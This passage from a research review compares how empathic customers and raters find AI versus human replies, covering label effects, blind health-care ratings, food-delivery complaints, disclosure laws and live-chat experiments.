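Carrilho and colleagues also argue that customers are less satisfied and less loyal because they perceive less empathy. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which splits the label's total effect on an outcome into an indirect part that runs through perceived empathy and a direct part that does not. For customer orientation in the first experiment, the calculation has three steps.

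1. The AI label lowers perceived empathy by 1.63 points.
2. Among people who saw the same label, each additional point of perceived empathy goes with 0.49 more points of customer orientation.
3. The indirect effect is the product, −1.63 × 0.49 ≈ −0.80. Carrilho and colleagues report −0.79, because they multiplied unrounded numbers.

The indirect effect through empathy was −0.79 and the direct effect was +0.21. Together they give −0.58, which matches the total gap of 0.59 apart from rounding. To estimate the precision of the indirect effect, Carrilho and colleagues recalculated it on 5,000 samples redrawn from their own data. The 95% interval was −1.21 to −0.45, which excludes zero. The direct effect was not significant, so they call the label's effect "fully mediated" by empathy.

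They make the same claim about loyalty, but it is much harder to accept there. The indirect effect was −0.39 and the direct effect −0.34, so empathy left nearly half of the loyalty gap unexplained. The direct effect was not significant, but with 130 people the estimate was very uncertain. The data are compatible with values from about −0.8 to +0.1, so the true direct effect could be larger than the indirect one.

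The main problem is in the second step, from perceived empathy to loyalty, and a larger sample would not solve it. The researchers randomly assigned the label but not perceived empathy, so only the first step is a causal effect. Participants rated Mario's empathy and their own loyalty in the same questionnaire, and the 0.24 points of loyalty associated with each point of empathy is a correlation between two answers from the same person. People who already meant to stay with the company may have given Mario higher empathy ratings, or a general impression of the call may have influenced both answers.

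An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the AI label lowers people's general liking for the agent by 1 point, and that liking determines both the empathy and loyalty ratings, each with some random error. Empathy itself has no effect on loyalty. If liking and the error in the empathy rating both have a variance of 1 within each group, an empathy rating 1 point higher will predict a loyalty rating 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 points higher. The estimated indirect effect will then be −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is half of the total effect. If the empathy rating is more precise, with an error variance of 0.25, the share rises to 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, or 80% of the total. The remaining direct effect will probably be too small to detect in a study with 130 people, and the result will be reported as full mediation.

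To find out whether empathy causes loyalty, researchers have to change the empathy and keep the label the same. Experiments that vary an agent's empathic wording come closer to this. The University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes a case in which such wording backfired.

### Sympathy that people know is simulated

*Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Behaviour*, reports four experiments that seem at first to contradict the results on Mario. Participants consistently preferred false empathy from a chatbot to false empathy from a human. The 1,435 participants imagined good or bad events, for example at work, in education or in a lottery, and told either a chatbot or a human about them. The agent then expressed false empathy, reacted neutrally or did not respond.

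The experiments tested two possible reasons for preferring one agent or the other. False empathy should be more disappointing from a chatbot if people expect chatbots to be more honest than humans, but more disappointing from a human if they expect chatbots to feel less. The results supported the second explanation. Cao and colleagues' interviews also fit it, since almost all of their participants described AI's empathy as programmed imitation, and people who already believe this have no reason to be disappointed when they learn that a chatbot's sympathy is simulated.

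The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments used different human agents and measured different outcomes. Carrilho and colleagues gave participants no reason to doubt that the human Mario meant what he said. The human in the simulated-empathy experiments was faking empathy, so the comparison was between two insincere agents. Participants in those experiments reported their overall impression and willingness to interact, and a person can prefer a chatbot on both counts while believing that it feels nothing.

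This matters for real help desks, where employees often display warmth they don't feel. If customers recognise an apology as routine, the human label may lose some of the advantage it has in a scenario. This is a guess, because the experiments with Mario did not vary how sincere the human seemed. A new experiment could easily test it by adding a human agent who is plainly reading from a script.

Another experiment with a human agent found almost no label effect. *Chatbots vs. Human Agents* (2025) compared human and chatbot communication in online retail, each in an emotional and a factual style. The four groups did not differ significantly in purchase intention or in perceived benevolence, usually defined in trust research as the belief that the other party has one's interests at heart. The only significant difference was that the emotional human scored higher on integrity than the factual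 chatbot. Those two agents differed in both label and style, so the result can't be attributed to the label alone.

### A label that people overlook

Participants can hardly miss who the agent is in a scenario, but van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024) found in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* that customers in a chat can. In June 2021, they had 194 people complain to a fictitious delivery company about a late, cold and wrong pizza. The story was invented, but participants typed their own messages to a scripted chatbot called Sara, which apologised and offered a full refund. For about half of them, Sara's greeting included the words "a chatbot". The two groups hardly differed in how friendly and helpful they found Sara (5.80 out of 7 with the disclosure, 5.68 without) or in their sense of being with another social being (5.83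 and 5.79).

This is weak evidence against a label effect, because the disclosure barely changed what people believed. Only 24% of those who received it could later identify the greeting they had seen. Without the disclosure, 67% already thought Sara was not human. The share who thought Sara was human was 27% without the disclosure and 14% with it, but this difference was not significant.

A rough calculation shows how much this dilutes the effect. Suppose that believing in a human agent raised these ratings by d = 0.9, about the size of the empathy gap for Mario. If the disclosure changed the beliefs of only 13% of people, the group averages would differ by about 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.12. With 194 participants, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4, so it would almost certainly have missed one of 0.12. Van der Goot and colleagues also included no human agent and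 no empathy scale. Their result is better evidence of what a one-word disclosure does than of how people judge an agent they know to be an AI.

The eight interviews held before the experiment give some idea of what customers attend to instead. Interviewees kept returning to the refund, and one remarked that Sara "still helped me, even though it's a machine". Some found the apologies less sincere once they knew a chatbot had made them. Interviewees rated Sara lowest on being "personal", with or without the disclosure, because the conversation seemed the same as any other customer's. Perhaps the standard script made Sara seem impersonal whatever the label, though seven of the eight had already guessed Sara was not human. All eight were in their mid-twenties, and all used the undisclosed version first.

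### How the outcome changes the comparison

Mario and Sara both gave customers what they wanted. When a request is refused, people judge the service less harshly if a chatbot handled it than if a human did, according to the marketing professor Shen Hao in an article from CUHK Business School. A plausible reason is that a refusal from a machine following rules seems less like a personal decision. If so, the rigidity that makes a chatbot's apology seem hollow may also make customers less critical of the company when it has to give them bad news.

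Earlier experiments had similar results. Van der Goot and colleagues cite work by Mozafari and colleagues in which disclosing that the agent was a chatbot increased trust if the chatbot had failed to solve the problem. Carrilho and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2023) in which customers were less satisfied with voice AI than with human agents when the recovery was only symbolic, such as an apology, but equally satisfied with both when it was economic. Mario's recovery included both a replacement and a gift card, and satisfaction was still lower for the AI, so compensation does not always remove the difference. Markovitch, Stough and Huang (2024) compared chatbot and human service after good and bad outcomes in three scenario studies with 714 people.

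### Imagined complaints and real ones

Scenario experiments are good evidence that the label alone can change ratings. Field studies can seldom show this, because a company's AI and its employees usually differ in more than the label. The effect is probably larger in these experiments than it would be for customers who only skim a greeting, because participants read a clear label shortly before answering questions about empathy.

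People who only imagine a complaint may also answer based on their general beliefs about AI. A real customer might resent an AI more because the annoyance is real, or care less about the agent because a replacement product is on its way. We can't tell which is more likely from ratings of an imagined call, and stated loyalty to an imaginary shop is a poor predictor of where people spend their money.

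The scripts also limit these experiments. Mario's lines came from an existing service script, and a programmed sequence of questions produced Sara's. Researchers still use such scripts in 2026. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* used pre-written replies to imitate the false product information that language models sometimes give. Fixed replies keep the wording constant, which an experiment on labels requires, but they also prevent the agent from responding to anything the customer says. If a participant imagining the call with Mario thought of needing the appliance for a dinner party that evening, neither the human nor the AI version could mention it. The experiments therefore measure the gap only for standard replies, which may fit the AI's reputation for being mechanical better than a human agent's for being flexible.

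## Written replies rated blind, and rated under true and false labels

To find out whether a person or an AI system writes the more empathic reply, researchers give both the same message to answer, remove the names and ask people to rate the replies. A shared script can't show this, because neither of them writes it for the experiment. Most of these comparisons come from health care, where clinics and online forums hold many real questions that a professional has already answered.

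### Blind ratings in health care

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, nearly all with blinded raters. In 13 of them, at least one AI model scored significantly higher on empathy than the professionals. Howcroft and colleagues could pool the figures from 13 studies, all of which used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found an average gap of d = 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20).

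If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0.87, this is Φ(0.62), or about 73%, so the professional's reply would still score higher in more than a quarter of such pairs.

The average covers very different results. Positive values in the table favour ChatGPT.

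| What the patients wrote about | Who wrote the human replies | Model | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| General health, on a public forum | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| General health, on a German website | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 |
| Laboratory results | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 |
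| Mental health | Licensed therapists and counsellors | GPT-4 | 0.97 |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and their clinical staff | GPT-4 | 0.83 |
| Autism | Physicians | GPT-4 | 0.80 |
| Questions at a hospital reception | Nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | Physicians, nurses and other staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 |
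| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between these results reflects real differences rather than chance. For the nine GPT-4 studies, their figures imply true effects averaging 1.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. A new study in another setting could therefore easily produce an effect anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9, so the pooled average is a poor forecast for any particular help desk.

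The hospital complaints are the closest match to commercial service, because service recovery is the patient relations officers' job. ChatGPT's lead over them was larger than its lead over any other group. The interval for that lead runs from 1.27 to 2.88, so its size is very uncertain, but even the lower end is large.

The dermatologists may have done better because they were answering their own patients and had access to their records. According to Howcroft and colleagues, this was true in only one other study, of messages to an internal medicine clinic, where ChatGPT's lead was also below average. A doctor who remembers the last appointment can mention details that a chatbot working from a single message doesn't have, and so can an employee who can see Ms Brandt's order history. Two studies can't establish this explanation, and the neurologists and rheumatologists nearly matched ChatGPT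 without knowing the patients.

### Short replies and onlooking raters

The raters in the 15 studies were clinicians, students, laypeople or patients who judged text alone, and none of them had asked the question being answered. All but one of the studies measured empathy with an unvalidated method, usually a single question. Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine.

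The human replies were often brief, too. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) reports that in the public forum study by Ayers and colleagues (2023), physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. Length probably accounts for some of the gap. In the breast reconstruction study, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the professionals' replies, but its brief replies did not score significantly higher. A long answer suggests that someone put effort into it, even though a language model can produce one in seconds.

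The 2026 review also pooled four studies and found an even larger lead for AI, d = 1.02 (95% interval 0.44 to 1.60). This is hardly independent confirmation, because at least three of the four are in the table above. The review is inconsistent about the fourth. Its methods section points to Ayers and colleagues' forum study, but its results section lists Yan and colleagues' (2025) study of inflammatory bowel disease, in which ChatGPT and the specialists scored almost the same (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). With Howcroft and colleagues' figures for the other studies, a simple average is about 1.1 with the forum study and 0.6 with the bowel disease study. The published 1.02 is much closer to the average with the forum study. If that was the fourth study, all four were already in the earlier review.

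In Yan and colleagues' study, raters found ChatGPT less empathic than the physicians in excerpts from consultations with several turns. A single well-written reply may suit a language model best.

A high empathy score is also little evidence that the advice is sound. In the German website study, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, though fewer than among the human experts' answers. The patients did not notice, and rated the flawed answers highly. Customers could similarly give a high empathy rating to a chatbot that promises them a refund the company won't pay.

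### When the real and stated authors vary independently

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, also measured the label effect, using a crossed design and 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues' forum study. Each question had two replies, one from ChatGPT and one from a physician on Reddit.

The 1,454 American participants each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. Ruben and colleagues labelled each reply as written by a physician or by a chatbot, regardless of who had really written it.

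| Who wrote the reply | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| **Text effect** | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

ChatGPT's text scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. Labelling a text as a physician's rather than a chatbot's raised its score by about 0.3 points, whichever source it came from. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT's text labelled as a physician's, and the lowest to physicians' text labelled as a chatbot's. The label's effect differed slightly between the two texts, but the difference was well within chance, so there is no sign that the chatbot label hurts a warm reply more than a curt one. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

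With truthful labels, ChatGPT's lead shrinks to 0.72 points (3.30 − 2.58). The AI loses its lead only where the label effect is larger than the text effect, which might happen if the human replies were better written.

Ruben and colleagues excluded about 40% of the people they recruited, including anyone who could not say who had supposedly written the reply. That left 978 people who saw the physician label but only 476 who saw the chatbot label. If people found the chatbot label harder to remember or believe, the two groups were no longer fully comparable. A separate comparison in the paper gives ChatGPT's replies an average of 3.25, which contradicts the table, where both of ChatGPT's scores are higher. These problems make the exact size of the text effect less certain, though its direction is clear.

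### What the AI wrote differently

Ruben and colleagues also had 11 students code the replies for 13 features, without telling them that any came from a chatbot. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11. ChatGPT also scored higher on validating feelings (1.81 against 1.19), on collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and on a combined measure of personalisation and active listening (2.41 against 1.56). The difference in reassurance was much smaller, and there was no difference in medical jargon.

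The physicians were unpaid volunteers answering strangers, and Ruben and colleagues warn that these physicians probably write differently to their own patients. Much of the text effect may therefore come from comparing hurried replies with replies that seem to have taken time. Employees with a long queue of complaints may write like the volunteers, so the comparison could still be realistic for a busy help desk. It is weaker evidence about how well people can write when they have time.

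The personalisation score is also hard to interpret, because it includes active listening. In the pair of replies that the paper prints as an example, the physician's is more tailored, contrary to the score. A 28-year-old with high blood pressure was terrified by an article that put life expectancy for an untreated heart defect at 35. The physician explained why an average does not determine what happens to one person ("YOU are not a statistic") and reasoned from the complications the patient did not seem to have. ChatGPT acknowledged the anxiety, described the condition and its treatment, and recommended a cardiologist. Most of its reply would suit another worried patient equally well. One example proves nothing about the other 64, but it suggests that readers can perceive attention in a reply with little tailoring.

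### Stronger human writers and truthful labels

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared GPT-4 with stronger human respondents. The human replies came from the best five of ten laypeople in one experiment, and from five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line in another. The people and GPT-4 answered the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. Raters saw the replies either without labels or with true ones.

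GPT-4's replies seemed more compassionate in every case, but true labels took away more than half of the lead.

| Human writers | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

The loss of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale is close to the label effect in the forum experiment, even though the topics and the human writers were very different. Ovsyannikova and colleagues didn't use false labels, so their figures can't show whether the AI label lowered the ratings of GPT-4's replies or the human label raised the ratings of the human-written ones.

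The crisis line volunteers' replies scored no higher than those of the selected laypeople, but the volunteers normally help people by telephone, so a written task did not draw on all their skills. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.71 against 0.51 in the experiment with the volunteers). This is relevant to customer service because people rarely write to a help desk about good experiences.

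### The same AI text under two names

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* reports nine studies by a team led by Matan Rubin. All 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies, and the researchers varied only whether they attributed the replies to a human or an AI. Unlike in most other experiments, the replies were addressed to the participants themselves. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while the other party supposedly wrote a reply, and then rated it.

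People who believed the answer came from a human perceived more empathy in it, felt more supported and had more positive emotions. The first study found a difference of d = 0.34, less than half the label effect in the imagined calls with Mario. The result held across different language models, response lengths and delays.

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a course project, repeated the opening study with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4. The label effect was d = 0.47 among 272 participants. With a sample of that size, this is compatible with the original 0.34, so it does not show that the penalty has grown. The result makes it less likely that the effect depended on one early model or disappeared as people got used to chatbots.

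Rubin's team also tested how much the AI label lowered ratings for different kinds of empathic reply, prompting the AI to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or care. Participants rated the understanding replies about the same whether they were labelled as AI or human, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. The label did affect ratings of replies that emphasised shared feeling or care. Zhao similarly found a larger gap for affective and motivational empathy, and no significant gap for cognitive empathy (p = 0.078).

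This pattern makes sense if people judge the claim along with the wording. Ms Brandt can check "You need the machine working by Friday" against her own message, whoever wrote it, but "I feel awful about this" is believable only from someone who can feel awful. The finding suggests that replies from a labelled AI agent should show an understanding of the problem and make few claims about feelings. However, participants in these studies were describing personal experiences, and may have wanted shared feeling more than a customer with a scratched appliance would.

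### Experiments that found a weaker label effect

Festor and colleagues interpret their 2026 experiments as a challenge to this research. They used a crossed design with 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4. The writers had to advise a friend facing a break-up and sound as human as possible. The researchers then chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human. Participants saw the advice under a human label, an AI label or, in the first experiment only, no label.

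In that experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on ratings of overall quality or any component of empathy. But the manipulation was weak, as 288 of the 931 people who started could not correctly recall what the instructions had told them. Festor and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 500 participants and repeated the label on every page, beside an icon of a person or a robot. This time the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of 5) and emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41).

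Those gaps of about 0.3 points are nearly the same as the label effect in Ruben and colleagues' forum experiment. Even in the first experiment, both the human and the AI texts averaged lower on all four measures under the AI label. The evidence therefore looks more consistent with a small, easily missed penalty than with none.

Festor and colleagues disagree with Rubin's team about motivational empathy, though much of the disagreement depends on the threshold for statistical significance. Rubin's team found that the AI label reduced perceived empathy when replies emphasised care. Festor and colleagues found no significant label effect on motivational empathy in either experiment, but they required p-values below 0.01, and the second experiment's result was 0.012. Under the usual threshold of 0.05, that result would have counted as a label effect, and so would the result for cognitive empathy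 (p = 0.04).

Other differences between the studies could matter. Rubin's participants received an answer to their own experience, whereas Festor's read advice meant for somebody else and may have cared less whether its author was sincere. Festor and colleagues also measured each component with one statement, which makes small effects harder to detect. They suggest that people may have become more used to AI-generated text, but Zhao's replication from late 2025 counts against this.

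The findings on the effect of the text do not conflict. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on cognitive empathy (4.17 against 3.50, d = 0.68) and motivational empathy (4.28 against 3.93). The paper also gives d = 0.68 for the motivational difference, but the averages and standard deviations imply about 0.38. The two kinds of text did not differ reliably in emotional empathy, which was also the component most clearly affected by the label.

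### Food delivery complaints before and after disclosure

*When customers know it's AI* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used 18 real complaints from food delivery platforms in China and the United Kingdom, along with the replies the restaurants and shops had posted. Half the complaints were routine, such as cold coffee or a missing straw, and half were emotionally charged, including one from a customer who had vomited after a meal. A generative AI system wrote a second reply to each complaint.

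Between October 2023 and January 2024, 180 people took part, most of them young and nearly two thirds in China. They each read three complaints, each with one reply. For each reply, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, and rated it. Hao and colleagues then revealed the true author, and the participant rated the reply again.

The ratings covered three kinds of fairness and several elements of service recovery. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, such as a refund, and procedural justice concerns how the company handles the complaint. Interactional justice concerns courtesy, respect and empathy, so it is the closest to perceived empathy. The first two columns of figures show the share of satisfied ratings before disclosure. The last two show the p-values for the change after disclosure, with those below 0.05 in bold.

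| Aspect of the reply | AI, satisfied | Human, satisfied | AI, change (p) | Human, change (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional justice | 70% | 59% | 0.57 | **0.004** |
| Procedural justice | 65% | 60% | **0.03** | **0.01** |
| Distributive justice | – | – | 0.05 | **0.007** |
| Apology | 66% | 55% | 0.35 | **0.002** |
| Redress (compensation) | 70% | 58% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Attentiveness | 67% | 63% | 0.99 | 0.12 |
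| Credibility | 66% | 65% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Facilitation (ease of complaining) | 58% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Before disclosure, the AI led on every aspect with a reported percentage. But the AI and the businesses had very different tasks. The AI was prompted to consider all three kinds of justice and six elements of good recovery, including apology, redress and attentiveness. This was practically a list of the qualities participants would later rate. The businesses had no such list, and they were replying in public to people who had criticised their food.

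Hao and colleagues summarise each reply in a few keywords, which show that the comparison was unequal. The keywords include an apology for 16 of the AI's replies and one of the human replies. The AI offered some form of compensation in at least 13 cases, and the businesses did so in about six. Many of the human replies made excuses, denied the problem or blamed the delivery driver. The customer who had vomited got a referral to a hotline from the business, while the AI offered an apology, an investigation, a refund and medical compensation.

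The AI could offer generous compensation because nobody had to honour its promises. Its 11-point lead on interactional justice therefore can't be attributed to empathic wording, since offering a refund may make the whole reply seem more respectful. A fairer test would give both writers the same guidance and compensation budget.

After disclosure, four of the eight ratings of the human replies changed significantly, as did one of the eight ratings of the AI replies. Hao and colleagues report that satisfaction with the human replies rose. With 16 tests, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, so the single AI result, at 0.03, is weak evidence of a real change. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a common and strict correction, leaves only the change for human apologies significant.

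These results are much milder than the paper's abstract suggests. It describes negative reactions to the AI's human-like language in emotionally charged cases, especially after disclosure. The reported tests combine routine and emotionally charged complaints, so they can't show that emotion made the difference. They also don't directly test whether the AI's ratings changed by a different amount from the human ones. The abstract also says that participants evaluated identical responses, but the human and AI replies were different texts. The table supports the narrower conclusion that people thought better of some human replies once they knew a human had written them.

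That differs from Festor and colleagues' first experiment, where unlabelled texts scored about the same as those labelled human, and those labelled AI scored slightly lower. Readers may assume that a person wrote unlabelled advice, so only the AI label is new information to them. Hao and colleagues' participants had just guessed whether each author was a human or an AI, so learning that it was a human could be a pleasant surprise. As more customers come to expect a machine, the label effect may increasingly be a bonus for companies that can truthfully say a person is answering.

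A weakness of the before-and-after design is that asking people to rate the same reply again straight after revealing its author encourages them to adjust their answer. By the second complaint, participants also knew that they would be told the author. The AI's ratings still hardly moved, which is mildly reassuring for companies that use it.

### When a company has to disclose the AI

AI text under a human name was the best-rated combination in the forum experiment, so companies may be tempted to use it, but doing so is often illegal. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A chatbot that signs its messages "Daniel, customer care" without disclosing that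 it is an AI would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

American rules on disclosing bots vary by state. California's bot law, passed in 2018, prohibits using an undisclosed bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale, so it may not cover a bot's apology for a scratched washing machine. Maine passed a broader law in 2025 that requires businesses to give clear notice if their chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

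Where such a duty applies, the relevant comparison is between truthfully labelled replies. AI replies were still rated higher on that comparison in the experiments by Ruben and colleagues and by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The effect of a notice also depends on whether customers take it in, and most of those who complained to the pizza chatbot Sara did not.

Replies that an AI drafts and an employee sends are a harder case. These laws are mainly about machines that deal with the customer directly, and a customer who writes to Daniel and gets an answer he has read and approved is arguably dealing with Daniel. Howcroft and colleagues recommend something similar for health care, with the clinician writing the content and the AI improving the tone. Such a reply might benefit from both the AI's wording and a human name. Ruben and colleagues consider it an ethical imperative to tell patients when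 a chatbot has helped, even though their own results suggest that doing so could lower perceived empathy. Not telling recipients is also risky, because they may suspect the AI's help. Rubin's team found that perceived empathy dropped when recipients suspected it, but the drop was not significant in Zhao's smaller replication.

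## Live conversations in experiments and in working customer service

Most of the replies compared so far were single messages, and many raters had not asked for help. A help desk customer can reply, notice that the agent has misunderstood, or demand to speak to someone else. The experiments that allow for this all took place outside commercial service. Researchers have also run large field experiments with real customers, but seldom asked them about empathy.

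### Discussing the news with a person or a chatbot

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, analysed 155 text conversations about news articles. In 59, both partners were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In the other 96, one partner was a chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 and on GPT-4 in 2024. Its instructions were to behave like a highly empathetic person, keep its replies to a sentence or two and not act like an AI language model, but the word "Bot" before each of its messages identified it as a chatbot.

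| Rating of the partner | Human | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| General empathy (1 to 7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Affective empathy (0 to 4) | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Cognitive empathy (0 to 4) | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Relating to the situation in the article (0 to 4) | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Closeness (1 to 6) | 4.23 | 4.28 |

People perceived significantly less empathy from the chatbot on every measure, but felt just as close to it. The t-tests imply a d of roughly 0.8 for general empathy, about the same as the label effect in the imagined calls with Mario, and about 0.35 for cognitive empathy. For general empathy, people were asked whether their partner had "genuine empathy", and anyone who believes that software has no feelings would have to say that the chatbot didn't. The affective questions, about whether the partner experienced similar emotions, have the same problem. The cognitive questions, about seeing the other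 person's point of view, are less affected, and the gap was smallest on those.

The chatbots' wording may also have contributed to their lower ratings. Liu and colleagues gave the conversations to GPT-4o without saying which partners were chatbots, and it too rated the chatbots as less empathic (4.10 against 4.98). This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o's ratings of the chatbots had almost no correlation with the users' own (0.06), and it identified who was a chatbot 61% of the time. Software that detects particular forms of empathy showed that the chatbots expressed more emotion than the humans but did less to interpret what the other person was feeling. Another model, which predicted empathy from word frequencies, showed no difference. Every participant could see who was a bot, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the label.

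Liu and colleagues also report that the chatbots scored higher on conversation quality, which only the 2024 participants rated. But this result comes from statistical models that compare chatbots and humans at the same level of perceived empathy. Each extra point of general empathy went with 0.37 more points of quality on a five-point scale for human partners, but only about 0.19 for chatbots. A conversation with a chatbot that seemed cold could still be pleasant, unlike one with a cold person. The humans usually received higher empathy ratings, so the chatbots' advantage at equal empathy may not hold overall, and the paper doesn't give the average quality ratings needed to check.

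These conversations also differed from those at a help desk. Participants did not need anything from their partner. They were discussing other people's misfortunes, and the human partner had read the same article and had feelings of their own about it, whereas a service employee has probably not just had the same problem as the customer. Most of the human conversations came from 2023 and most of the chatbot conversations from 2024, so differences between the two groups of participants could also have affected the results.

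### When people choose who answers

Customers can often choose between using a chatbot and waiting for an employee. Wenger and colleagues studied that choice with written replies rather than live chats. Participants imagined themselves in several situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in the night. Each time, they chose between decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI" and received a reply that actually came from that source. In the first two experiments, the AI replies came from ChatGPT-4o.

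| Participants | Human replies written by | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults online | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Selected laypeople and crisis line workers | 62.1% | 0.18 |

The ratings in the first row combine several judgements of the reply's quality, and those in the other two rows are for empathy alone. In all three experiments, participants chose a human more often than an AI, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The preference for humans was fairly mild, since choosing at random would give 50%. Participants showed this preference even though they made 16 or 20 choices each and most tried both decks.

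The AI's lead nearly disappeared when the human replies were better. The last experiment in the table also used different situations, half of them happy, so better writing may not explain the whole change. Participants in the first two experiments thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. Among the students in the second experiment, perceived effort was more closely related to empathy ratings for human replies than for AI replies, perhaps because effort from a person is a better sign of caring.

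In a further experiment, 148 people described six experiences of their own and chose who should respond to each. GPT-4o or another online participant then wrote the replies, and participants began rating them about eight hours later. Wenger and colleagues call it a paradox that people preferred human responders but rated AI replies higher, and they report that this held across different samples and materials.

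In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI or a human, regardless of their preference, and told them which it was. Participants chatted live by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners had the same instructions as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, the sample included 944 Americans who had shared an experience.

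| Participant's choice | Talked to AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 358 people | 258 people |
| Human | 171 people | 157 people |

Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it perceived 0.72 points more empathy than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the difference was not significant, but they were still 0.52 points more satisfied with the AI than with a human. These results differ sharply from those of the conversations about the news. Here the models were newer, participants discussed their own problems, and the human partners were strangers doing a task rather than people reacting to the same article. Any of these could explain the change.

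The researchers randomised which partner participants got but not which one they chose, so the experiments don't establish that choosing AI itself improves the experience, although the paper's title suggests it does. People who chose AI already believed that it would judge them far less than a human would, and those who chose a human already expected more emotional support from a human. The experiments therefore show that AI's advantage depends on who is using it, but not that a retailer could raise its chatbot's ratings by letting customers pick an agent. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not participants had wanted an AI, which suggests that the two groups reacted differently to similar replies.

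In these two experiments, 69.6% and 63.2% of participants chose the AI, whereas most choices in Wenger and colleagues' experiments went to humans. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation with a stranger makes people more worried about being judged. If so, the preference for AI should vary between service encounters. Ms Brandt has no reason to be embarrassed about a scratch on a new washing machine, but a customer who has fallen behind on the payments might prefer to tell an AI.

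Preferences also changed with experience. After the chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people chatted daily with ChatGPT, and the share willing to discuss personal issues with AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share did not rise among people assigned to impersonal topics, so a month of routine questions about deliveries and refunds might not make customers more willing to confide in a chatbot.

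### What field experiments have measured

Four field experiments have tested AI with real customers. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied an AI that made sales calls. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) told some customers of a telecommunications company that people were working behind its chatbot. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that handled complaints and queries on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises an experiment in which Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas gave customer service employees suggested replies written by AI.

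| Experiment | Measure of empathy | Main other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
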